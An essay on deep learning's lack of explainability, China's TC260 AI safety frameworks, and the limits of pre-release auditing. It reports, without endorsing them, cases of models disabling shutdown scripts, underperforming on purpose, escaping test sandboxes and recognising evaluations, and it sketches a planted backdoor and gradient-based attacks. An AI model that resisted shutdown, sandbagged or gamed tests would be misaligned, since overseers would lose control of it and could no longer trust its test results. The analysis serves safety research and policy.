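# The lack of explainability in deep learning as an official AI safety risk, and whether opacity is a security problem

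## What it means that a deep learning system cannot be explained

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's general-purpose AI, including chatbots, image generators and software agents. Engineers set up a large network of simple calculations and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. They do not write out the rules the system follows. The trained system often works very well, but often nobody can say why it produced one output rather than another.

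In September 2024 a Chinese standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), made this familiar research problem an official risk. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists poor explainability first among the risks inherent in AI. Poor explainability is also a security problem if it helps attackers. That is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly we don't know when we can't explain a system.

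### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units, loosely called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. This function is usually max(0, z), which replaces the total, z, with zero if it is negative.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, work through about the smallest interesting case. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. A single weighted sum cannot do this. When the first input is 0, the output has to rise with the second input. When the first input is 1, it has to fall. One fixed weight on the second input cannot do both, and the best-fitting sum outputs 0.5 every time. Two units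 in between are enough:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every number in this network is visible, but the rule "exactly one" is not written anywhere, so a reader has to work it out. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both are on, in which case subtracting it twice cancels the count. This is a good explanation, but it is possible only because a person can hold the whole network in mind and check every possible input.

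Even for a network this small, the inputs and outputs do not show how it works inside. A different network, with a = max(0, x1 − x2), b = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = a + b, gives the same four answers, but it compares the inputs where the textbook network counts them. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. Testing only the four expected inputs would not reveal this difference, but someone who understood how the networks work inside could predict it, which is the main practical reason for looking inside.

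### What billions of weights change

The weights in the textbook's worked example were picked by hand, but in a real system they come from training. The training procedure measures how wrong the output is, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The training examples specify what the last layer should output, but not what the layers between the input and the last layer should do, which is why engineers call those layers hidden.

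So there is no reason to expect the hidden layers to be readable. Goodfellow and colleagues note that training would usually not find the clean whole-number solution in their example, and that the solution it reaches depends on the starting values. If the weights going into h1 are multiplied by 0.37 and the weight coming out of it is divided by 0.37, the network's output stays exactly the same. There are infinitely many such versions, and training does not select for the one that a person would find easiest to follow.

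Scale also makes deep learning systems hard to explain. Large models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spread information across many units, so it is hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out what networks compute, gives the underlying reason: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

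Researchers understand some parts of deep learning systems. Barez and colleagues describe early layers in image networks that detect edges, single units in text networks that track quotation marks or brackets, and small working "circuits" that researchers have identified in language models. "Cannot be explained" is shorthand for the weaker claim that nobody can yet explain an arbitrary output of a large model completely and reliably enough to depend on the explanation. The methods that offer partial explanations can also mislead.

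Anyone with the weights, the input and the settings of the run can in principle repeat a deep learning system's calculation and write down every intermediate number. The record would be accurate but billions of lines long, and it would not explain what people want to know about the system.

### Secrecy, expertise and the model itself

People call AI opaque for different reasons, which need different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, most people's lack of the technical training to read what they are shown, and the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. Burrell calls all three opacity, but security claims are easier to judge if "opacity" refers only to what comes from the model itself and "secrecy" to what somebody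 withholds.

Disclosure would fix the secrecy around AI models. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this never leaves the company. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or the model's security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. They treat these information gaps as separate from the gaps in scientific understanding, and add that the information gaps would remain even if scientists fully understood how the models work.

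Disclosure alone does little for people who lack expertise. If the three lines of the small network above were published, someone who had never seen such a formula would still need some teaching, or an expert they trust to read it for them. This is a real obstacle for courts, journalists and customers, but it is an ordinary one that they already deal with when they hire an accountant.

Many developers now publish their models' weights, which provides something close to a natural experiment on the opacity of the model itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a 2026 paper on open models, defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the part that cuts text into pieces the model can process), a full account of its architecture and the code to run it. Nothing in such a model's calculation is secret, but the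 reasons for its outputs are still missing.

Public weights let outsiders inspect a model and look for its vulnerabilities, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasises, and some scholars argue that this helps people find and patch security flaws sooner. But developers cannot recall weights once they are released, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Outside researchers need the weights to study the inside of a model, but they still have to work out how to explain what it does.

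### Explainability and its neighbours

Writers often use four similar-sounding terms in this area interchangeably. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan application and the bank turns the applicant down.

*Traceability* means being able to reconstruct which inputs, model version, tools and people led to the outcome. The bank's decision is traceable if the bank can retrieve the application, the exact model that scored it and the name of the officer who signed off. *Transparency* means disclosing facts about the system, such as what data the bank used to train the model and how often the model is wrong. A bank can have both traceability and transparency even if nobody understands its model.

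*Interpretability* is the extent to which people can understand a model's internal workings, and the word also refers to research that seeks this understanding. *Explainability* is the extent to which a person can get a true and usable account of why the system produced a particular output. A billion-line record of the model's multiplications is true, but a person can't use it as an explanation. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's income is usable but may have nothing to do with what the model computed.

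The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, draws roughly the same distinction between interpretability, which concerns how a model functions internally, and explainability, which concerns why it made a particular decision. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both under "interpretability", and its separate entry for "algorithmic transparency" also covers the model's inner workings. This ambiguity matters in regulation, because a demand for transparency could mean a fact sheet that any company can write quickly or an account that no company can supply. *Transparent AI* notes that few regulations define what a sufficient explanation would be.

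"Black box" has two meanings. Security testers use it to describe access. With black-box access they see only a model's inputs and outputs, and with white-box access they also see its weights and internal activity. Other people use "black box" to mean that nobody can explain why the model produces the outputs it does, even with full access. An open-weight model is a white box in the first sense but still largely a black box in the second. The China Media Project, explaining how TC260 uses the term "grey box", describes a developer who knows part of how the network is arranged but not everything. That is probably a fairer description of today's large models than "black box".

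### Safety, security and *anquan*

In English engineering usage, safety is freedom from unintended harm and security is resistance to someone trying to cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. This works well against noise but is useless against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key, even if the damage to the message is identical to what noise would cause.

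Safety and security are also separate properties in AI systems. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can protect its data well but give biased advice. Lin and colleagues analyse a security problem in terms of an asset to protect, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. They list interpretability as a safety tool, useful for debugging and accountability, and warn that more transparency might also help attackers find a model's weaknesses.

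Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them each time. The dictionary entry *安全* lists "security check" and "safety instructions" as everyday compounds. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of a draft national standard, renders the two uses of *anquan* in the Chinese title as "Cybersecurity" and "Safety". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" throughout its opening, which discusses Asimov's laws of robotics and public worry about AI, topics most English speakers would associate with safety. The word also has a political sense. Hellström's *Security*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, explains that "state security" in Chinese usage includes protecting the Communist Party's hold on power.

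The title of TC260's framework has also been translated both ways. When version 2.0 came out in September 2025, SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) used "Safety" in the title, and CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) used "Security". TC260 itself chose "safety" for the first version, since it supplied the English text. But that version's list of "safety risks" includes stolen parameters, planted backdoors and adversarial attacks, which are security matters under the English distinction. So we cannot tell from the label on the explainability entry whether the drafters had accidents or attackers in mind, and they may well have meant both.

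English usage does not always follow the textbook distinction between safety and security either. Bengio and colleagues count protection from malicious misuse as part of safety. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy interpreted the change as a possible narrowing of focus.

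### Three different claims

People who call opacity a security problem may be claiming that it is itself a vulnerability, that it hides vulnerabilities, or that regulators should require interpretability. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Suppose someone tampers with the small network by adding a third unit, h3 = max(0, x1 − 1), and adding 5·h3 to the output. For inputs of 0 or 1 the new unit is always zero, so all four rows of the table stay the same and every test passes. But an attacker who can enter the values 2 and 0 now gets an output of 5 instead of the original network's 0. Anyone who reads the weights of a network this small would spot the extra unit immediately, but nobody would find it among billions of weights just by reading them.

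The vulnerability here is the planted unit, and opacity hides it from the defender. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that makes opacity a risk factor, a condition that raises the likelihood or severity of harm. How much it raises them depends on what else the defender can do. For example, the owner of this network could block the attack without understanding the network, by rejecting every input other than 0 and 1.

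The claim that opacity is *itself* a vulnerability is harder to defend. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, so an attacker would have to gain from the missing explanation itself. Removing the planted unit from a huge network leaves the network just as unreadable as before, but this attacker has nothing left to exploit. Readability alone doesn't protect a system either. If a bank scores applicants with a simple formula that anyone can read, a fraudster can read it and fill in the form accordingly. "Vulnerability" could be stretched to cover anything that makes a defender's job harder, but then the claim means only that opacity hides things.

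Whether regulators should *require* interpretability is a policy question that depends on several further premises. Inspecting a model's internals would have to reliably catch attacks that testing misses, assessors would need a way to check that developers had complied, and cheaper controls, like the input check above, would have to fall short. Even if opacity hides many flaws, the requirement could be a bad one if no existing method can satisfy it. It could also be a good rule for reasons unrelated to attackers, since the loan applicant deserves a reason even if nobody has tried to hack the bank. To defend it as a security requirement, its supporters have to say which attacker it would stop and what that attacker can access.

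## How governments came to list poor explainability as a safety risk

TC260's entry on explainability is about outputs going wrong and nobody being able to find out why. Version 1.0 of the framework lists it before bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output and adversarial attack. Several of those entries involve attackers, but the explainability entry does not mention one.

### Four complaints in one sentence

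TC260 says the "black-box or grey-box inference process" of deep learning results in "unpredictable and untraceable outputs", which makes it hard to fix anomalies quickly or to trace their origins and hold someone accountable.

That is four separate complaints. In the earlier example of the bank's loan model, testers want to *predict* before launch how the model will treat applicants who don't resemble those in the test data. After a refusal, an investigator wants to *trace* the decision to something in the application or the model. An engineer then has to *correct* the model without breaking something else. Finally, a court may have to decide who is *accountable*: the bank, the developer or whoever supplied the data.

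Strictly speaking, only tracing an output to its cause inside the model is a matter of explainability. A good explanation makes the other three easier, but they are possible without one. The bank can estimate how often the model is wrong by running it on old applications with known outcomes. It can overrule a bad decision the same day, or go back to last month's version of the model. Who is responsible may depend on a contract.

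The Chinese text makes a more cautious claim than the official English, as the China Media Project's translation of version 1.0 shows. TC260 also produced the official English, so the difference is not an outside translator's mistake. The table compares both with the Chinese wording of version 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026.

| | 1.0, official English | 1.0, Chinese (translated) | 3.0, Chinese (translated) |
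|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning process | "black-box or grey-box" | "in black and gray box mode" | opaque |
| Link to the outputs | "results in" | "may lead to" | may lead to |
| Prediction | "unpredictable" | "difficult to predict" | hard to predict |
| Cause of an output | "untraceable" | difficult to "accurately attribute" | hard to attribute |
| What goes wrong | "anomalies" | "anomalies" | anomalies, faults and errors |
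| Correction | "challenging to quickly rectify" | "difficult to quickly correct" | hard to correct quickly |

The English wording states a possibility as a certainty and describes something difficult as impossible. Taken literally, "unpredictable" is wrong. A spam filter that sorts 99 out of 100 messages correctly is quite predictable overall, even if nobody knows what it will do with the next message. The Chinese wording is much easier to defend, and "accurately attribute" allows for rough or partial explanations.

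"Untraceable" also blurs a distinction that is clear in the Chinese text of version 3.0. The drafters use *guiyin* (归因) for attributing an output to its cause, which takes some insight into the model, and *suyuan zhuize* (溯源追责) for tracing a fault to its source and assigning responsibility, which mostly takes good records. An English reader could reasonably conclude from "untraceable" that better logs would solve the whole problem.

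The Chinese text is probably the authoritative one. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that the framework was written mainly for domestic use. The Chinese government launched version 2.0 at its own annual cybersecurity week instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. If they are right, citing "unpredictable and untraceable" as China's official position overstates that position.

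### What TC260 wants developers to do about it

The framework pairs its risks with technical countermeasures. Version 1.0 lists only two countermeasures for the six risks from models and algorithms. One is a general call for secure development standards, to remove flaws and discrimination and make models more robust. The other, 4.1.1(a), covers explainability. TC260 wants "explainability and predictability" to improve constantly, so that developers can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and output results. The explanations should also accurately reflect how the system produces its outcomes.

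Any competent company can document its interfaces and describe how many layers its network has, but explaining a large model's reasoning logic and outputs is an open research problem. The explanations must also be accurate, which is harder than making them plausible. But there is no threshold, deadline or test, so a developer who made a little progress each year could claim to comply.

The China Media Project called this part of the framework wishful. It argued that developers cannot remove the black box because of how language models are built, and that TC260 conceded this by calling for more research later in the same document.

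Version 1.0 also contains two more practical measures. TC260 wants developers to be transparent about the principles, abilities, uses and risks of their products. It also wants a traceability system for AI services, with digital certificates for systems that serve the public and labels on AI-generated output. So the drafters had separate remedies for secrecy, missing records and opacity, even though their English entry on explainability combines tracing and explaining.

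### The entry in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, the new version added a third category of risks, for wider effects on society and the environment, and a five-level scale from low to extremely serious risk. The level depends on where an organisation uses the system, how capable the system is and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer singled out the new material on open-source models, jobs, weapons and loss of human control.

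Explainability stayed in version 2.0 of the framework, though it was not among the headline changes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists it among the technical measures, alongside adversarial training, watermarking and kill switches. The article also mentions rollback to earlier versions during development and logging during operation. Sheehan and Singer add circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These tools address the complaint about quick correction because an operator can shut a system down or restore an earlier version without knowing what went wrong.

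TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the explainability entry but changes its wording and position. It splits the old group of model and algorithm risks in two and lists the model risks first: hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks and behaviour that departs from what developers expect. Insufficient explainability is now the first of the algorithm risks, which moves it from first to fifth among the inherent risks. The entries are lettered rather than ranked, so the move is not evidence of a demotion.

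The wording changed only slightly. "Black and grey box" became "opaque", and "anomalies" became "anomalies, faults and errors". Dropping the word "accurately" made the claim about attribution slightly stronger. All three terms in the new list describe malfunctions, and the text still doesn't mention an attacker. Tampering with weights and planting backdoors appear under the model risks, in the entry on injection attacks.

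TC260 now uses the same Chinese word, *butouming* (不透明, opaque), for two different problems. It describes the model's reasoning in the explainability entry, and the rules that companies build into closed models in the entry on safety mechanisms. Outsiders struggle to audit these rules because the company designs them alone. This second problem is secrecy, which the company could end by publishing the rules. TC260 also criticises open models in the same entry, partly because developers can't update every copy.

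The strongest argument in version 3.0 for looking inside models is in neither of these entries. Under unexpected behaviour, TC260 warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide what they can do and refuse instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of three things:

- Models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could carry on with a task.
- Models that recognised a test and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
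- Models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

TC260 treats these as problems for human control and for the validity of safety tests, but they also bear directly on the complaint about prediction. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a worse guide to how it will behave in use, and a way to check its internals becomes more valuable. TC260 does not make this connection in either entry.

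### What agents add

Much of what is new in version 3.0 concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers, payment services and other software. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the reason is that models have moved from answering questions to taking actions that affect the physical world.

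TC260 lists four groups of risk for agents. An agent may have too many permissions, or someone may steal its credentials. While planning, it may misunderstand its goal, drift from it or have it hijacked. The tools it calls may be compromised and send back false data. Its memory may be distorted, poisoned or stolen. The framework also has a new appendix on managing the risks of agents. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, far more than either of the other two appendices.

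An agent that pays the wrong supplier shows how this changes the question of explainability. Perhaps someone stole its login, or a compromised invoicing tool gave it a false account number, or an attacker had altered its stored notes. Investigators with decent logs could find any of these causes without understanding the model. They would need to explain the model's reasoning only if the login, the tool and the notes all turned out to be fine and the agent had simply made a bad plan. So agents raise the stakes of an unexplained error, but they also leave more of a trail than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. (The trail is only useful if someone set up the logging beforehand.)

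State media emphasized this kind of practical control. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the national broadcaster, describes efforts to strengthen safety testing, content identification and traceability so that people can detect, locate and deal with problems. These measures are close to a list of tasks based on the old explainability entry, but they don't include making models explainable.

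Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, told the broadcaster that there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components or for the strength of safety guardrails.

### Who writes the frameworks, and how much they count

TC260 sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 released version 2.0 with CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre, and the acknowledgments include leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC data and technology centre, research institutes and companies for version 3.0, again under the CAC's guidance.

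None of the three versions is binding. The China Media Project called the first a roadmap, or even a wishlist, for how the authorities want industry to think. Wen told China Daily much the same about the third, and added that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products.

The frameworks matter mainly because parts of them become standards, sometimes very quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Within another nine months, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States.

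TC260 also issues softer guidance. In May 2026 it published principles for ethical and safe AI applications, covering automated decisions, algorithm governance, content labelling and other areas, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026).

Labelling is a natural early candidate for a standard because an inspector can check whether a label is there. It is hard to see how an inspector would check that a company was constantly improving its model's explainability. This difference may affect which parts of the frameworks are ever enforced, regardless of their place on the list.

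Listing a risk is weak evidence that it is a priority. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and say it is unclear how the Communist Party ranks them. So far, China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and less to address concerns such as privacy and discrimination.

### An older Chinese diagnosis

The argument behind the explainability entry predates 2024. TC260 published a white paper on AI security standards in 2019, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a fuller version of the argument in December 2020. 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020) wrote that version, *人工智能安全框架（2020年）* ("AI Safety Framework"), with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and others, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau.

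In 2020, CAICT named three unresolved technical limits of deep neural networks: weak robustness, unexplainability and bias. TC260's 2024 list began with the same three. After the list was reorganized in 2026, they are the only entries left under algorithm risks, so the official classification is again almost identical to CAICT's.

魏 and colleagues also gave fuller reasons than TC260 does. One of their six safety goals is that people should be able to explain an AI system's behaviour. Otherwise, they argued, people cannot say why an algorithm made a decision, understand how it works inside, or locate its faults. They called explainability the foundation of AI safety because it helps developers diagnose and repair a model's built-in defects.

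Their other relevant goal is to make incidents traceable. They argued that unexplainable algorithms make it hard to establish what caused a security incident and who was behind it, and that traditional security audits are inadequate for this. But they proposed a tracing system tailored to each business, so they evidently thought companies could trace incidents reasonably well before anyone had solved explainability.

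They also sorted defences using a five-level scale borrowed from network security: sound design, passive defence, active defence, threat intelligence and legal counter-measures against attackers. They put better explainability in the first level, sound design, and detecting attacks as they happen, including attempts to use a backdoor, in the second, passive defence. In this scheme, engineers build in explainability to make a system sounder and use other tools to deal with attackers.

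### How other governments classify it

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Sheehan and Singer compare the Chinese framework to it because both are voluntary. The NIST framework starts from the properties of a trustworthy system. It lists "explainable and interpretable" separately from "secure and resilient", which covers problems such as poisoned training data and stolen models.

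NIST recognises risks from a lack of explainability. It suggests managing them by describing how the system works in terms that suit the user's role and knowledge, and it notes that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. But explainability is one of several desirable properties, so an organisation can trade it against the others. NIST gives the example of a possible conflict between interpretability and privacy.

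Anyone comparing the documents could easily misread their terms. NIST uses "explainability" to mean how a system operates and "interpretability" to mean what an output means given the system's purpose, which is nearly the reverse of the usual distinction in AI research.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, treats poor explainability as a research priority. Much like TC260, it starts from the problem that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. TC260 then discusses correction and accountability, whereas the American plan notes that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan sets out a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, but does not tell developers to explain their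 systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is harder to classify. It is a scientific assessment, so it proposes no rules. It treats the poor understanding of models' inner workings as a gap in knowledge that makes other risks harder to manage, which is closer to a risk factor than to a risk in its own right.

Its companion on the research side is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting in Singapore that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes itself as a scientific consensus on what to research and "not a policy document". One of its concerns is that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

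Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles for managing risk from AI agents. Traceable identity, auditability and legibility are the closest to explainability. Good identification and records can largely satisfy the first two, much like the traceability Chinese officials emphasise. Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If that is right, better explanations would have made little difference in those cases.

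Of these documents, only the Chinese ones list poor explainability as a risk in itself. NIST treats explainability as a desirable property, and the American plan makes interpretability a research priority. An officially listed risk calls for a countermeasure, and someone will eventually ask whether companies have put it in place. A government that makes the problem a research priority instead has to fund the work, and is in effect admitting that the methods aren't ready.

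### Is the listing really increasing?

There is little evidence that governments are adding explainability to their risk lists at a growing rate. TC260 has published the entry three times in three years, but that is one committee renewing one entry, and the diagnosis goes back at least to 2020. The rest of the list has grown in the meantime.

Interest in explainability outside China also goes back years. DARPA began funding research on explainable AI in 2017, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, included "transparency and explainability" in its AI principles in 2019.

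Attention to explainability has spread beyond specialists. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, covers it in a report on AI in finance, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission by an AI insurance company. But governments and international bodies also publish far more about AI than they did in 2019, which alone would lead one to expect more mentions of explainability. To show that more of them see opacity as a risk, one would need to find bodies that used to list explainability as a desirable property or research topic and now list its absence as a risk. NIST and the White House had not made that change in these documents.

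These bodies give reasons that are mostly about safety and usefulness: foreseeing errors, repairing them, assigning blame, and trusting a system enough to use it. The closest any of them comes to a security argument is CAICT's 2020 claim that unexplainable algorithms hamper the investigation of security incidents. That harm comes after the attack, when opacity makes it harder to find out what the attacker did. Showing that opacity helped the attacker get in would take a further argument.

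## What an auditor can and cannot establish before release

TC260's first complaint about deep learning is that its outputs are hard to predict. Before a release, developers and outside auditors mostly deal with this by running the model many times and checking what it does. They can learn a great deal this way, but a set of tests that finds no problems establishes less than it seems to, partly because of simple arithmetic.

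### Testing as sampling

Suppose a model fails in some fraction p of its uses, and an auditor runs n tests that are independent of each other and typical of real use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The borderline value is:

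(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower that limit to one failure in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. Whether AI needs that level depends on the kind of failure. A rate of 300 in a million would be acceptable for badly formatted answers but not for deleted company databases.

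Real tests often break the assumptions behind the bound. Anthropic has tested its Claude models with scenarios meant to tempt them into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the test report Anthropic published with the model, describes this suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). A thousand variants of one scenario provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests, because a model that passes one variant will probably pass the rest.

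The 3/n bound also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to make the network fail, so it applies to ordinary users but not to attackers. An auditor could run ten million ordinary tests on the small network with the planted extra unit and never see a failure, while an attacker who knows the trigger would succeed every time.

Auditors can also search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of sampling typical ones. A clean result then means that one team found no such inputs with the tools and time it had. That is useful to know, but auditors can't convert it into a failure rate.

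### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also a poor sample of real use if the model can distinguish between them. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment included remarks that it might be in a test, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail suite because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

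In 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found no egregious misalignment, meaning no gross departure from what the developer intended. But the model's output mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

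All of this counts only what the models wrote. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked at internal activity, and it found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that system card, gives a breakdown by turn of conversation:

| Evidence that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
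| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written remarks only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

In the turns with clear internal signs that the model suspected a test, it mentioned the suspicion less than one time in twenty. If the internal measurement is roughly right, an auditor who only reads transcripts will miss nearly all of this suspicion. But the measurement also has gaps, since it detected clear signs in only about a quarter of the turns where the model openly wrote that it might be in a test.

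Later models seem to be better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 reports that in coding tasks where the model had a good chance of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges, but not the code itself.

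*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review, finds mixed evidence on how much models generally change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models' remarks about testing had little causal effect on their benchmark behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about a possible test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic tried suppressing this recognition in Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting the model's internal activity, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave.

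A model's remarks about being tested may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test.

Models recognise tests more often when the scenario is strange, and they recognise safety tests more readily than tests of ability. So the auditor loses confidence in the tests that cover rare and dangerous situations. If a model recognised 29% of tests at random, this would hardly matter, because the auditor could discard those tests, keep 7,100 of the original 10,000, and accept a limit of 0.042% instead of 0.03%. If a model can distinguish nearly all tests from real use, as may be the case for Sonnet 5, there is no obvious set of tests it doesn't recognise for the auditor to keep.

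### What more access would allow

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures without assumptions like those behind the 3/n bound. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

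Casper and colleagues recommend white-box access, and also what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These allow quite different kinds of work, and most of it doesn't require anyone to understand the model:

| What the auditor does | Access needed | Does it depend on interpreting the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Run test sets, try attacks by hand | Black-box | No |
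| Use gradients to search for inputs that cause failure | White-box | No |
| Retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | White-box, or a retraining service | No |
| Examine what the internal activity represents | White-box | Yes |
| Search the training data, read past test results | Outside-the-box | No |

A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. An auditor with the model's weights can use gradients to search step by step for an input that makes the model fail. The result often looks like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. Outsiders without the weights can sometimes develop such an attack on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way. An auditor with only black-box access may therefore be no better equipped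 than an attacker.

Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it, and retraining on a few new examples may bring it back. An auditor can therefore retrain the model to see what could happen if someone stole it or the developer let customers retrain it.

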